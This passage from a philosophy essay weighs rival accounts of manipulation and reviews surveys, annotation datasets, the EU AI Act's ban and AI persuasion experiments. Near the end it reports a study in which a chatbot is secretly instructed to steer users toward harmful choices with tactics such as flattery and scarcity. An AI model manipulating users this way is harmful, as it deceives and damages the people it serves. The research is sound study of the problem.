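In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle says it "remains to be seen" whether people will accept his claim about weakness of will, and he cites Cohen's criticism of it. One reason for doubt is that a father who also thinks his son is too young for a phone might calmly weigh the nagging and decide that giving in is best on the whole, for the sake of a month of peace. He wouldn't be acting against his better judgement, so on the Mistake Account the pressure works as manipulation only on the mother, even though the son nagged both parents in exactly the same way.

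Noggle could say that the father has made a different mistake, such as caring too much about a quiet evening. Or he could accept the result and say that the boy merely made refusing unpleasant, and the father chose to avoid that. Neither reply is absurd. But if many people who give in to pressure have weighed it correctly, the account will leave out a lot of what we ordinarily call manipulation.

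In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk raises a harder case of pressure. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If she rightly believes him, eating the lunch is probably sensible. It isn't weakness of will, and Mark may not have tricked her into believing or feeling anything inappropriate. A defender could say that such a serious threat is coercion rather than manipulation, but emotional blackmail is one of Noggle's own standard examples of manipulation. Klenk also describes Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. This case is less convincing because the story doesn't mention anyone trying to influence him.

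Klenk criticizes the 1996 account, which he says "fails where it matters most" because it can't identify a single kind of norm that all manipulators try to make people violate. Besides pressure, he describes two politicians who take advantage of people whose minds are working properly. One makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, knowing that their anger will annoy undecided voters and help his campaign. The other doesn't care about the environment but wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting it. Anger is a fitting response to sexist remarks, and good arguments ought to convince people, so it isn't obvious what fault either politician induces.

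One possible reply is that the voters falsely believe that the second politician cares about the cause and will act on it. Klenk anticipates something like this. He says that if the voters' only mistake is to act on an insincere influence, then manipulation is the attempt to make someone violate a norm about not being manipulated, which is close to circular. But the reply doesn't need such a norm, because voters should want to know what a politician is likely to do in office, and her convictions are relevant to that. Similarly, the first politician's opponents may be overlooking the fact that an outcry will help him. If so, their anger can be justified even though it is a mistake to express it in the way he wants.

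This reply has limits. If the second politician keeps all her promises purely to win the next election, it is harder to say that the voters have made a mistake that matters, but also less clear that she has manipulated them. Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* defends Noggle's account against a related challenge from Gorin.

Klenk also thinks Noggle misdescribes what manipulators want. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants students to eat salad and isn't trying to make them choose for a bad reason, even if he accepts that as a side effect. Klenk concludes that we should look at what manipulators fail to care about, not at a fault they are trying to cause.

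This is a serious objection to the 1996 account, since many manipulators just want a sale or a vote and would be equally happy if the person had a good reason to buy or to vote their way. It is weaker against the 2025 definition, on which manipulation "operates by" introducing a mistake, because an influence can work that way even when nobody is aiming at the mistake. But the less manipulation depends on the influencer's aims, the less natural it is to judge the mistake by the influencer's standard.

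Cohen's other criticism is of Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Noggle holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong because it gets someone to make a mistake, and mistakes are bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain this. The encyclopedia entry adds that people often experience manipulation as a violation. An ordinary mistake, such as adding up a restaurant bill wrongly, doesn't violate anyone.

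It seems to matter who causes the mistake. If you trip on a loose stone you have had bad luck, but if someone sticks out a foot you have a complaint against him. The badness of the mistake is therefore only part of what explains the sense of violation. Noggle addressed the other part more fully in his 1996 paper. He argued that people, as rational and moral agents, are trying to believe what is true, do what they have most reason to do and feel what is appropriate, and that to deliberately thwart them is to treat them as less than persons. This explains the sense of violation better than the badness of mistakes does, though it applies most clearly to people who intend to lead someone astray.

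### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Where a mistake could lie | Influencer's standard | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | False belief and unfounded jealousy | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Cigarette packet | Too much fear | Not manipulation, if the agency thinks the fear is deserved | Not manipulation, if the fear matches the danger |
| Surgeon who says "90% survive" for its effect | Too little attention to the risk, or a decision that depends on the wording | Manipulation only if she thinks the wording will distort his thinking | Manipulation if the wording does distort his thinking |
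| Irving's guilt trip | Undeserved guilt, or giving in against her own judgement | Manipulation if he is counting on either | Manipulation if either is what moves her |
| Interview suit | A false impression of the applicant | Not manipulation, unless he expects the suit to mislead | Not manipulation, if the interviewers allow for it |

Irving's openness doesn't change the verdict, because Tonya can know exactly what he is doing and still feel guiltier than she should. Interviewers who know that applicants dress up won't conclude from the suit that the applicant always looks like that. They may conclude only that he takes the interview seriously, which is probably true.

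## Manipulation as interference with responding to reasons

Defenders of the trickery account have to find a mistake even when a patient reaches the right decision because of a particular word. Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that damages or disregards the connection between a person's reasons and what he does.

### Making deliberation worse

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz wrote that coercion changes a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Iago, for example, leaves Othello free to trust his wife but distorts how he decides whether to do so.

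This suggests an answer to the ubiquity objection, since an influence can affect how we decide without perverting it. But Raz doesn't say here what an unperverted decision looks like. If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, his view has the same problem as the loose reading of "bypassing reason", which counted wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation.

Jason Hanna (2015) adds a condition by suggesting that manipulation, or at least some types of it, intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. He can accept that non-rational means are everywhere, because many of them, such as a surgeon's calm voice, don't harm a patient's thinking. Deliberation can also worsen by degrees, so Hanna can rank the surgeons in the series without saying which is the first manipulator.

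It is hard to say what the person's thinking must be worse than. A patient who hears "90% survive" probably thinks no worse than if he had heard "10% die", but worse than if the surgeon had given both figures and explained them. The right comparison seems to be the best explanation she could easily have given, since patients expect that from a surgeon. People expect less from a car salesman, so whether something counts as manipulation will depend partly on the setting.

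### Manipulating with good reasons

Hanna's definition requires non-rational means, but Gorin argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that a manipulator may need only sound arguments. In one example, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and criticising liars to win your trust, but then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read the man's journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, even though your reasoning had worked perfectly.

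One could answer that he was only preparing to manipulate you. A burglar who befriends a woman to find out where she keeps her key, but moves abroad before using it, hasn't burgled her.

In another of Gorin's stories, the plan succeeds. A presidential candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then brings in emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. We can even suppose the popular policies were the right ones. Still, a defender of the trickery account can reply, as with the insincere environmentalist, that her voters were mistaken about what she would do in office.

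Gorin's positive account has the advantage that it also covers Adams, who doesn't mislead Wilson about his aims. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, says that manipulation fails to track reasons, and he describes three ways this can happen:

- The influencer doesn't believe the target has good reason to do what he wants. Adams doesn't think Wilson has good reason to drink.
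- The influencer believes the target has good reason, but this isn't what moves him. Carlos tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He thinks it was, but he would have said so anyway, because he has had a bad performance review.
- The influencer is moved by the target's reasons but chooses a method purely for its effect. A doctor frames the figures so that her patient will agree to an operation that is good for him.

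A sincere persuader, by contrast, will typically stop if she realises halfway through that her argument is unsound, even if you haven't noticed and are agreeing with her, because she wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. By 2018 Gorin was defining manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and he added that the target's rationality may be intact.

This answers the ubiquity objection because emotional influence can track reasons. A friend who shows you photographs of a famine is tracking reasons if she would put them away once she learned the famine was over. Tracking also comes in degrees, as we would expect from the vagueness objection. One surgeon stops recommending an operation as soon as something else would be better for the patient, another stops only when the operation becomes clearly dangerous, and a third, who earns a fee for each operation,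 never stops.

### Using people's agency against them

On Renzo's definition, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can lead people to fail to do what they have reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. An example of the second is a patient who agrees to a beneficial operation because of the word "survive".

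Renzo also denies that manipulation bypasses our rational faculties. He thinks manipulators exploit our ability to act for reasons to undermine our attempts to do so. Iago couldn't use the handkerchief to deceive Othello if Othello didn't draw conclusions from evidence, and Irving's guilt trip would fail if Tonya didn't care how her choices affected other people. This may explain why people who discover they have been manipulated often feel foolish as well as angry.

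Renzo can therefore say that a warm voice or a striking photograph is harmless unless someone uses it to obstruct the audience's efforts to respond to reasons. He can also accept borderline cases, because there is no exact point at which we stop responding adequately to reasons. His appeal to intention is more doubtful and faces the same objection as Noggle's 1996 account, since many manipulators just want to make a sale.

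### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Suppose a meditation app sends its users reminders. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders because they help users see that they have reason to meditate, but they are if they would have sent the same reminders regardless, just to get people to use the app more. Meditation may be good for the users in either case. Parents who get a toddler into bed by whatever works also count as manipulators, because they care about the child's reasons but not about helping him see them. Klenk suspects that this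 is often permissible.

Klenk points out, against Sunstein, that we often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. Someone who shouts "Look out!" gives you no time to deliberate, but she shows you an excellent reason to jump. So influence can be innocent without going through reflection. Klenk admits that his definition covers very many economic transactions, since sellers seldom aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He can accept this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. His reply to the ubiquity objection is therefore fairly modest, since he denies that manipulation is everywhere but accepts that there is a lot of it.

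He is less flexible about vagueness. He says that an act either is or isn't manipulative, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. That is hard to believe, because carelessness comes in degrees too. For example, a shop assistant might want her customer to buy the right coat, but not enough to mention that it will be half price on Monday.

### Which reasons count?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. Someone's reasons may depend on the facts or her beliefs, and on her own interests or what she owes others.

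Gorin describes a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who has at most six months to live. She thinks no treatment is futile, and demands an expensive one for a minor condition. Her doctor has already decided that other patients need it more. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and she turns it down. Her own values gave her good reason to insist on the treatment, though she may have had good moral reason to give it up. The doctor therefore led her away from one set of reasons and towards another.

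We don't always have to choose which reasons count. Ms Jackson refused because of how the doctor presented the figures, which isn't a good reason of any kind, so Renzo can say she fell short whichever reasons we count. Adams is also easy to classify. He doesn't care about Wilson's health, values or duties, so he is indifferent to her reasons in every sense.

The ambiguity matters most when the influencer does care about reasons of some kind. Mike thinks his fear ought to matter to Janice, and he shows it to her. If a father's fear gives a grown woman a reason to stay at home, he is revealing a reason, though perhaps pressing it too hard; otherwise, he is distracting her from the reasons she has. Which he is doing depends on what daughters owe their parents, and we can't settle that by defining manipulation.

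For medical consent, it seems best to go by the patient's own values, after correcting any factual mistakes, because the decision is his. But this wouldn't work for moral persuasion, because someone who describes a slaughterhouse to a man who has never cared about animals is trying to show him a reason that his present values don't include.

### Do nudges give reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy claims that many nudges give people reasons. An employer's default pension plan, for example, may amount to a recommendation from people who understand pensions, and an employee without time to study the alternatives can sensibly follow it. Similarly, a patient who hears "90% survive" can perhaps infer that his surgeon thinks the odds are good, and her opinion is evidence.

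If Levy is right, less influence is non-rational than it seems, so the ubiquity objection is weaker. How much weaker depends on why nudges work. Suppose a patient knows that his surgeon tossed a coin to decide which figure to mention. He can't take her wording as advice, so if it still affects his decision, he isn't responding to a reason.

Even if Levy is right, nudges can still be manipulative. A shelf at eye level still looks like a recommendation when the supermarket has sold the space to the highest bidder. Even the handkerchief Iago plants gives Othello some reason to be suspicious. If giving a reason were what distinguished persuasion from manipulation, Levy's claim would leave little difference between them. This is a problem for Hanna, whose definition of manipulation requires non-rational means, but much less of one for Gorin and Klenk, who can ask why the influencer gave that reason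 and whether he would have given it anyway.

### True and relevant reasons

In a harder case, the persuader uses only accurate and relevant arguments. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts would mislead him, so she leaves them out.

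Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it: Anna is trying to persuade Bob; she sincerely believes that her conclusion is true and justified; she knows of true information that Bob might take as important evidence against it; she withholds the information for that reason; and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. If she left the information out only because she ran out of time, or because she knew Bob already had it, she wouldn't be manipulating him.

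Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob, who hasn't agreed to a discussion on these terms and is entitled to reach his own conclusion. Her method also fails what he calls a "sunlight test", because it can't work with Bob's understanding and consent. He considers the objection that we tolerate other non-rational influences, such as jingles, perfume and attractive models. He replies that we expect those influences and can step back from them to think, whereas Anna has interfered with the thinking itself.

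The other accounts have trouble explaining what Anna does wrong. She uses arguments, so she doesn't meet Hanna's condition about non-rational means. She would presumably give up her case if she found it unsound, as Gorin's sincere persuader would. She isn't clearly careless either, because Klenk's definition mentions only the reasons *for* what the influencer wants, and she is happy to show Bob those. A defender of any of these accounts could add that the method must present the reasons on both sides fairly. This seems the right fix, but Anna will reply that the facts she left out aren't reasons.

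Breakey avoids that dispute by asking what Bob would find relevant. Stephen John, whom he criticises, is more sympathetic to concealment. John argues that laypeople have a mistaken picture of how science works, so being open about normal scientific practice can make them doubt important truths such as global warming. Breakey answers that hiding this practice treats people's beliefs as instruments. He adds that people who discover the concealment will trust the experts less, and that persuaders tend to overestimate how often they are right.

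A simple calculation shows how much selection can do. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Ten independent facts bear on it. Three favour it at 2 to 1, meaning that each is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The other seven count against it at 2 to 1. To combine the facts, we multiply the odds:

- *All ten facts:* 2³ to 2⁷, which is 8 to 128, or 1 to 16. The probability that the claim is true is 1/17, about 6%.
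- *The three favourable facts alone:* 2³ to 1, which is 8 to 1. The probability is 8/9, about 89%.

A listener who hears only the three, and doesn't know that anyone selected them, can reason correctly and still be 89% confident of something that is probably false. In a more realistic example from Gorin, a researcher is recruiting terminally ill patients to test a drug. He tells them truthfully that it has serious side effects, but that patients in an earlier study lived twice as long on it as on the standard drug. He doesn't mention that they lived two months instead of one.

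What the listener knows about the speaker makes a great difference. Suppose he knows that there are ten facts, that she will present three favourable ones whenever she can find them, and that each fact has a 2/3 chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. She will almost always find three if the claim is true, but she will also find three about 70% of the time if it is false. Hearing them should therefore raise his confidence only from 50% to about 59%. If he knows instead that she would present *every* favourable fact, he can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, and his confidence should fall back to 6%.

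### Would she have argued the same way anyway?

Gorin's and Klenk's accounts suggest a counterfactual test, which is whether the influencer would have pushed the same way if the reasons had supported the opposite conclusion. Iago would have, and so would a salesman who works on commission, but a friend who recommends her dentist wouldn't if the dentist were bad. One conversation may not be enough to apply the test, but sometimes we can look at a person's record. A broker who recommends the same fund to every client, whatever their circumstances, probably isn't responding to their reasons.

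But well-meaning manipulators pass this test. The surgeon who invents a telephone call from her patient's children might never have made it up if the operation had been a bad idea. So we also need to ask whether she would have used this method even if it did nothing to help him see his reasons. She would have, so she fails this second test, as does the surgeon who says "90% survive" purely for its effect. Anna also fails it if seeing one's reasons includes seeing the reasons on the other side.

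Honest lawyers do badly on the first question. A defence lawyer argues for acquittal because she represents the defendant. Like an AI system that argues any assigned side, she would have argued for conviction if that had been her job. Yet it would be strange to say that she manipulates the jury just by making the best honest case for her client.

Klenk could say that if the lawyer is careless about the jurors' reasons, she manipulates them permissibly. Breakey's more natural answer is that jurors know lawyers present one side. They can allow for this, as the listener did when he settled on 59% instead of 89%. They also hear from the other lawyer. If the other lawyer presents all seven unfavourable facts, the jury can reach the correct 6%. But if a time limit restricts each lawyer to three facts, jurors who take them at face value will end up at 50%. One-sided argument is therefore excusable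 in an adversarial system only if both sides have a proper chance to speak.

This excuse depends on openness, but it doesn't cover Adams, even though Wilson knows exactly what Adams is doing. A juror who knows that an argument is one-sided can ask what the lawyer left out, but Wilson's knowledge doesn't make her want the drink any less. The excuse also doesn't cover a lawyer who stirs up the jury's prejudices, and it is weaker where people's expectations are unclear. Breakey gives the example of someone whose best friend sells cars, and who might expect the friendship to come before the sale.

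### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Worsening deliberation | Failing to track reasons, or carelessness | Intentional interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Cigarette packet | Not manipulation, if the fear helps smokers take the danger seriously | Not manipulation, if the agency chose the picture because it shows the danger | Not manipulation |
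| Surgeon who says "90% survive" for its effect | Manipulation, compared with giving both figures | Manipulation, though for the patient's good | Manipulation, if she means the wording to decide the matter |
| Irving's guilt trip | Manipulation, if the guilt is undeserved or excessive | Manipulation, if he would have used guilt whether or not she deserved it | Manipulation, if he means the guilt to crowd out her reasons |
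| Interview suit | Not manipulation, if the interviewers allow for it | Strictly manipulation, but harmless | Not manipulation |

Irving tried to make Tonya feel guilty only after he ran out of reasons, which suggests that he would have done so whatever her plan was. But if her plan is selfish and he wants her to see that, feeling guilty may help her see a reason she has been ignoring. The applicant would have worn the suit even if he were wrong for the job, but the interviewers can discount it, as jurors discount a lawyer's enthusiasm for her client.

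## How ordinary people, annotators and lawmakers sort the cases

So far philosophers have sorted Iago, Irving and the surgeon mostly by their own intuitions. That isn't enough to support the reply from paradigm cases, which predicts that people in general will agree about the cases at each end of a series and disagree about those in between. It would count against the reply if people disagreed about Iago as often as about the surgeon. It would also count against it if their verdicts depended mainly on whether they liked the influencer, since that would suggest people use "manipulation" to mean persuasion by someone they oppose.

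A fair test of whether people disagree mainly about doubtful cases has to pick out those cases in advance. If researchers call a case doubtful because people disagreed about it, disagreement is bound to cluster in doubtful cases. One independent way to identify a doubtful case is to check whether philosophers' definitions of manipulation classify it the same way. The definitions agree that Iago manipulates Othello, but they differ on whether open guilt trips are manipulative.

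### Ratings of forty techniques

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to imagine that someone was trying to talk them into something they might be reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. Participants rated 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions. These are the average ratings for seven of the techniques. The spread is the standard deviation, which is larger when people disagree more.

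| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Spread | Harm | Hiddenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 1.47 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Use humour | 2.81 | 1.53 | 2.22 | 4.75 |
| Make an emotional plea | 3.63 | 1.29 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Give compliments or flattery | 3.64 | 1.19 | 2.39 | 4.13 |
| Elicit feelings of guilt | 4.49 | 1.10 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Apply peer pressure | 4.87 | 1.48 | 4.60 | 2.66 |
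| Threaten | 6.60 | 1.04 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

The participants clearly distinguished giving reasons from making threats. When Muir and colleagues grouped the ratings statistically, the best fit was two groups, one for persuasion and one for manipulation and coercion together. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the persuasion group, twelve fell mainly into the other, and ten split between them. Those ten include emotional pleas, promises of rewards and appeals to social norms, and all average between 3.3 and 4 on the scale. This is roughly what the reply predicts, though the researchers' only evidence that these techniques are doubtful is that the ratings split.

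Guilt-tripping is more informative, because we had a separate reason to expect disagreement about it. Yet the spread of its ratings is the second smallest of all 40 techniques, and 130 of the 160 ratings fell into the manipulative or coercive group. Ordinary speakers seem to agree about guilt trips much more than philosophers do in their definitions. This counts against the hidden influence account, and against treating open guilt trips as an edge case.

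The scale weakens this evidence because it puts manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion. Someone who thought guilt-tripping was simply a moderate amount of pressure would also choose a number near 4. The descriptions were also very general. The largest spread, 2.23, was for "make a request", presumably because some people pictured a polite question and others a demand. They may have disagreed about what was happening rather than what to call it.

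### Do people require hiddenness, harm or intent?

In the same survey, techniques that people placed nearer coercion also tended to seem more harmful to them (a correlation of 0.42), but not more hidden (−0.05). They thought being friendly and helpful hid the speaker's intentions best. The correlation with hiddenness doesn't show much about whether people think manipulation must be hidden, because every theory counts threats and intimidation as open. The ratings for guilt and peer pressure are better evidence that people don't require manipulation to be hidden. The survey didn't test whether they require it to be intentional.

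In *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, the psychologist Magda Osman asked 399 people for everyday examples of psychological research being used to influence them unconsciously. Almost half of the examples came from marketing and 7% from politics, according to Queen Mary University of London's *People think marketing and political campaigns use psychology to influence their behaviours*. A larger study by Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, collected examples from 961 people in 27 countries. Marketing again came first, with 45%. Age, religion, politics and country of residence didn't reliably predict how people rated their experiences, and people thought they had kept some free choice even when someone had manipulated them.

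The same researchers report "remarkable agreement" across three studies, with 222, 377 and 283 participants, in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*. This means that differences such as age and political affiliation hardly affected the pattern of ratings. Two people of the same age and politics could still disagree about a particular advertisement. The pattern depended more on whom people had in mind. Those thinking about people in general most often suspected hidden manipulation in research and therapy, while those thinking about their own lives suspected it in media and marketing. Because the questions were about influence outside awareness, we can't tell from the answers whether people would also call open influence manipulation.

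Dekker (2024), in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, tested several philosophical accounts of manipulation by showing 100 Dutch citizens an invented campaign that used social norms to change how people use energy. Participants were more likely to find the campaign manipulative if they thought that it bypassed reason, or that its makers did not care about giving them reasons. Believing that the campaign was covert or a trick did not predict this judgment, although participants often mentioned both features when they described manipulation in their own words.

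This seems to support Klenk, who co-supervised the thesis, but another result counts against his account. Participants who saw a version of the campaign that gave no reasons for its goal found it more indifferent and more covert, but no more manipulative. If indifference made people see manipulation, this version should have seemed more manipulative too. The sample was also small, highly educated and recruited by convenience, so the study can't show which account is right.

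### Reasons and allegiances

An experiment in the United States tested the sceptic's suspicion that people call influence manipulative when it comes from someone who isn't on their side. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, analysed answers from 403 people who imagined being swayed against re-electing a mayor. The influencer either gave reasons or gave none, and was either a close friend who shared the participant's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview the participant didn't know. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 100, how manipulative the influence was.

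People found the influence less manipulative when it came with reasons, as most philosophers would expect. They also found it less manipulative when it came from the like-minded friend, and this effect was about four-fifths as large. A second story, about an app that encourages healthy eating, gave similar results with 428 people, but its version without reasons used subliminal images, so the influence was also more hidden.

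The sceptic is partly right, because allegiance affects the verdict. In the voting story, the friend's worldview made about as much difference when he gave reasons as when he gave none. It makes sense to give more weight to a friend's unexplained opinion when he shares our values, but a listener can assess reasons without trusting the person who gives them. But reasons also affected the verdict, whoever gave them.

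The ratings also show that people usually use "manipulative" as a criticism. In the voting story, people who found the influence more manipulative also tended to find it more objectionable (a correlation of 0.62). This fits Noggle's view of the ordinary word better than Cohen's view that it is morally neutral, although the correlation is far from perfect.

Agreement can be weak even about examples that researchers designed to be clear. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that short statements and headlines were manipulative. One manipulative item was a warning not to trust an economist about inflation because he had been fined for reckless driving. Items of that type averaged 4.69, while neutral counterparts such as "Economists explain how recessions occur" averaged 3.59. For two other tactics, the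 gap was about 0.7 points. Since individual ratings typically varied by about 1.6 points, many people must have rated the neutral items as more manipulative than other people rated the manipulative ones.

Few people would seriously argue that the headline about recessions is a borderline case of manipulation. More likely, some people distrust headlines in general. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) found across five studies that consumers who were strongly motivated to make sense of their surroundings saw persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't. Disagreement can therefore come from people's mistakes as well as from a vague word. This helps the reply from paradigm cases but also makes it harder to refute, because its defender can always blame an awkward result on careless raters.

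### How far annotators agree

Computer scientists who want software to detect manipulation first need people to label examples. They usually report how well these annotators agree as a kappa score, which compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

MentalManip, an early dataset from 2024, contains 4,000 dialogues from films. Later projects have used less scripted material. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students judged whether each of a set of reality television conversations contained any manipulation, with a kappa of 0.43. For *CLAIM* (2025), annotators labelled courtroom dialogues. In a check of 100 dialogues, kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was.

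If half of the dialogues were manipulative, two annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.68 would then mean that they agreed on 84% of the dialogues, and a kappa of 0.43 would mean about 71%. Annotators would not agree this often if "manipulative" had no shared meaning, but at 71% they would still disagree about more than a quarter of the dialogues.

Kappa doesn't show which conversations annotators disagree about. The students who worked on *SELF-PERCEPT* found it easier to agree about conversations without manipulation. They found shaming and anger fairly straightforward, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. These may be hard because annotators lack a fact they need, rather than because the boundary between persuasion and manipulation is blurred. For example, they can't tell whether someone is feigning innocence unless they know whether he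 is innocent.

None of these surveys and datasets reports a test of whether people disagree mostly about cases chosen in advance as doubtful. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) describes 5,000 dialogues from web videos and separates out those on which all the annotators agreed. Someone could use this dataset to check whether the remaining dialogues are the ones on which philosophers' definitions conflict.

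The definition a project adopts also affects which cases count as manipulation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* defines manipulation as influence for the manipulator's benefit, so a surgeon who frames the odds purely for her patient's good would not count as a manipulator. If annotators applied that definition consistently, their agreement would show that it is usable, but not that it is correct.

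Even if people agreed perfectly without a definition, we couldn't tell from their agreement which feature they were responding to. Agreement can also change for bad reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility of an AI system that influences its users' views about what counts as manipulation. Its users might then agree with each other more than before but be wrong.

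### The European Union's ban

Legislators have to write rules before anyone has settled these questions. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans companies from selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
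3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't cover everything we might call manipulation. Suppose an AI system told a patient that 90% survive an operation, and chose that wording because it gets more patients to sign. Even if this was manipulation, it would be hard to show significant harm when the operation was his best option.

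In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion from the ban and defines persuasion as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them able to choose freely. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so the ubiquity objection doesn't apply to this definition. The Commission associates manipulation with covert techniques, exploiting vulnerabilities and serving the manipulator's interests. This account combines parts of several philosophical accounts without choosing between them.

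The Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on its other conditions. Personalised recommendations can count as persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on preferences that users control. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone uses a deceptive technique and causes the kind of harm that the ban is meant to prevent. But a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, although it respects the user's reason no more than the fraudulent one does, because the discomfort of giving up isn't significant harm.

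These conditions don't remove vagueness either, because "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" all come in degrees. But they move the legal boundary well away from compliments and ordinary advertising, so in most cases where it is hard to say whether something is manipulation, it is still clear whether the ban applies.

### Sunstein's case for a legal right

Sunstein begins his 2025 book on manipulation by asking which of eight acts are manipulative. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night!" without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees. In another, a father urges his adult child to visit by recalling the years he spent raising the child and wondering aloud how long he has left to live. Sunstein doubts that a single definition covers everything we call manipulation. He also asks whether a definition is supposed to capture what most people think and, if so, whether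 we should settle it by a survey.

*Evaluating Manipulation* argues that manipulation is wrong for two separate reasons. It fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about what is good for them. A defender of autonomy and someone who cares only about welfare can therefore both object to it.

He is more cautious about turning this moral objection into law, because a general ban on manipulation would be vague and too broad. Lying isn't generally illegal either. He would start with particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent. So he needs only an approximate definition. Legislators can use it to find practices worth banning, then describe each one in terms a court can apply. A rule requiring hotels to advertise the full price, for example, needn't mention manipulation.

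Such a rule shows that manipulation can be regulated even if the concept is vague. It doesn't show what, if anything, hidden fees have in common with the father's appeal. Nobody proposes to outlaw the father's appeal, although the British survey suggests that people largely agree that guilt-tripping is manipulative. Legislators also have to consider how much harm a practice does, how easily a court could prove it, and whether they want the police to investigate family phone calls.

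## Experiments on disclosure and on persuasion by AI systems

The disclosure test is partly a test of whether an influence would still work on someone who knew how and why it was being used. Philosophers usually answer this by imagining how the person would react. Experimenters can measure the reaction by telling some people about the influence but not others, then comparing how much each group's opinions change. AI systems are convenient for these experiments because researchers can have the same system try to persuade hundreds of people and know exactly what instructions it has.

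### Disclosing that an AI system wrote the message

One common proposal is to label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study by Stanford researchers, tested this. Participants read messages about public policies. The researchers told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

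Other experiments had more mixed results. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people liked vaccine messages less when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a health authority. In another experiment, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it. The survey also describes a study in which people who learned that advice they had received came from an AI considered the source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice or pass it on.

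These results provide little evidence for or against the hidden influence account. A label reveals who wrote a message, but readers of a message in favour of a policy can usually see its purpose without a label. If they are responding to the argument, the author's identity shouldn't matter much, because the argument is equally good whoever wrote it. It also wouldn't matter much if they were hardly thinking about the message. The surgeon's patient would learn very little from a note saying that a surgeon had written "90% survive", because he needs to know why she chose those words.

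### Disclosing the aim and the technique

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) disclosed much more. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday question, and secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

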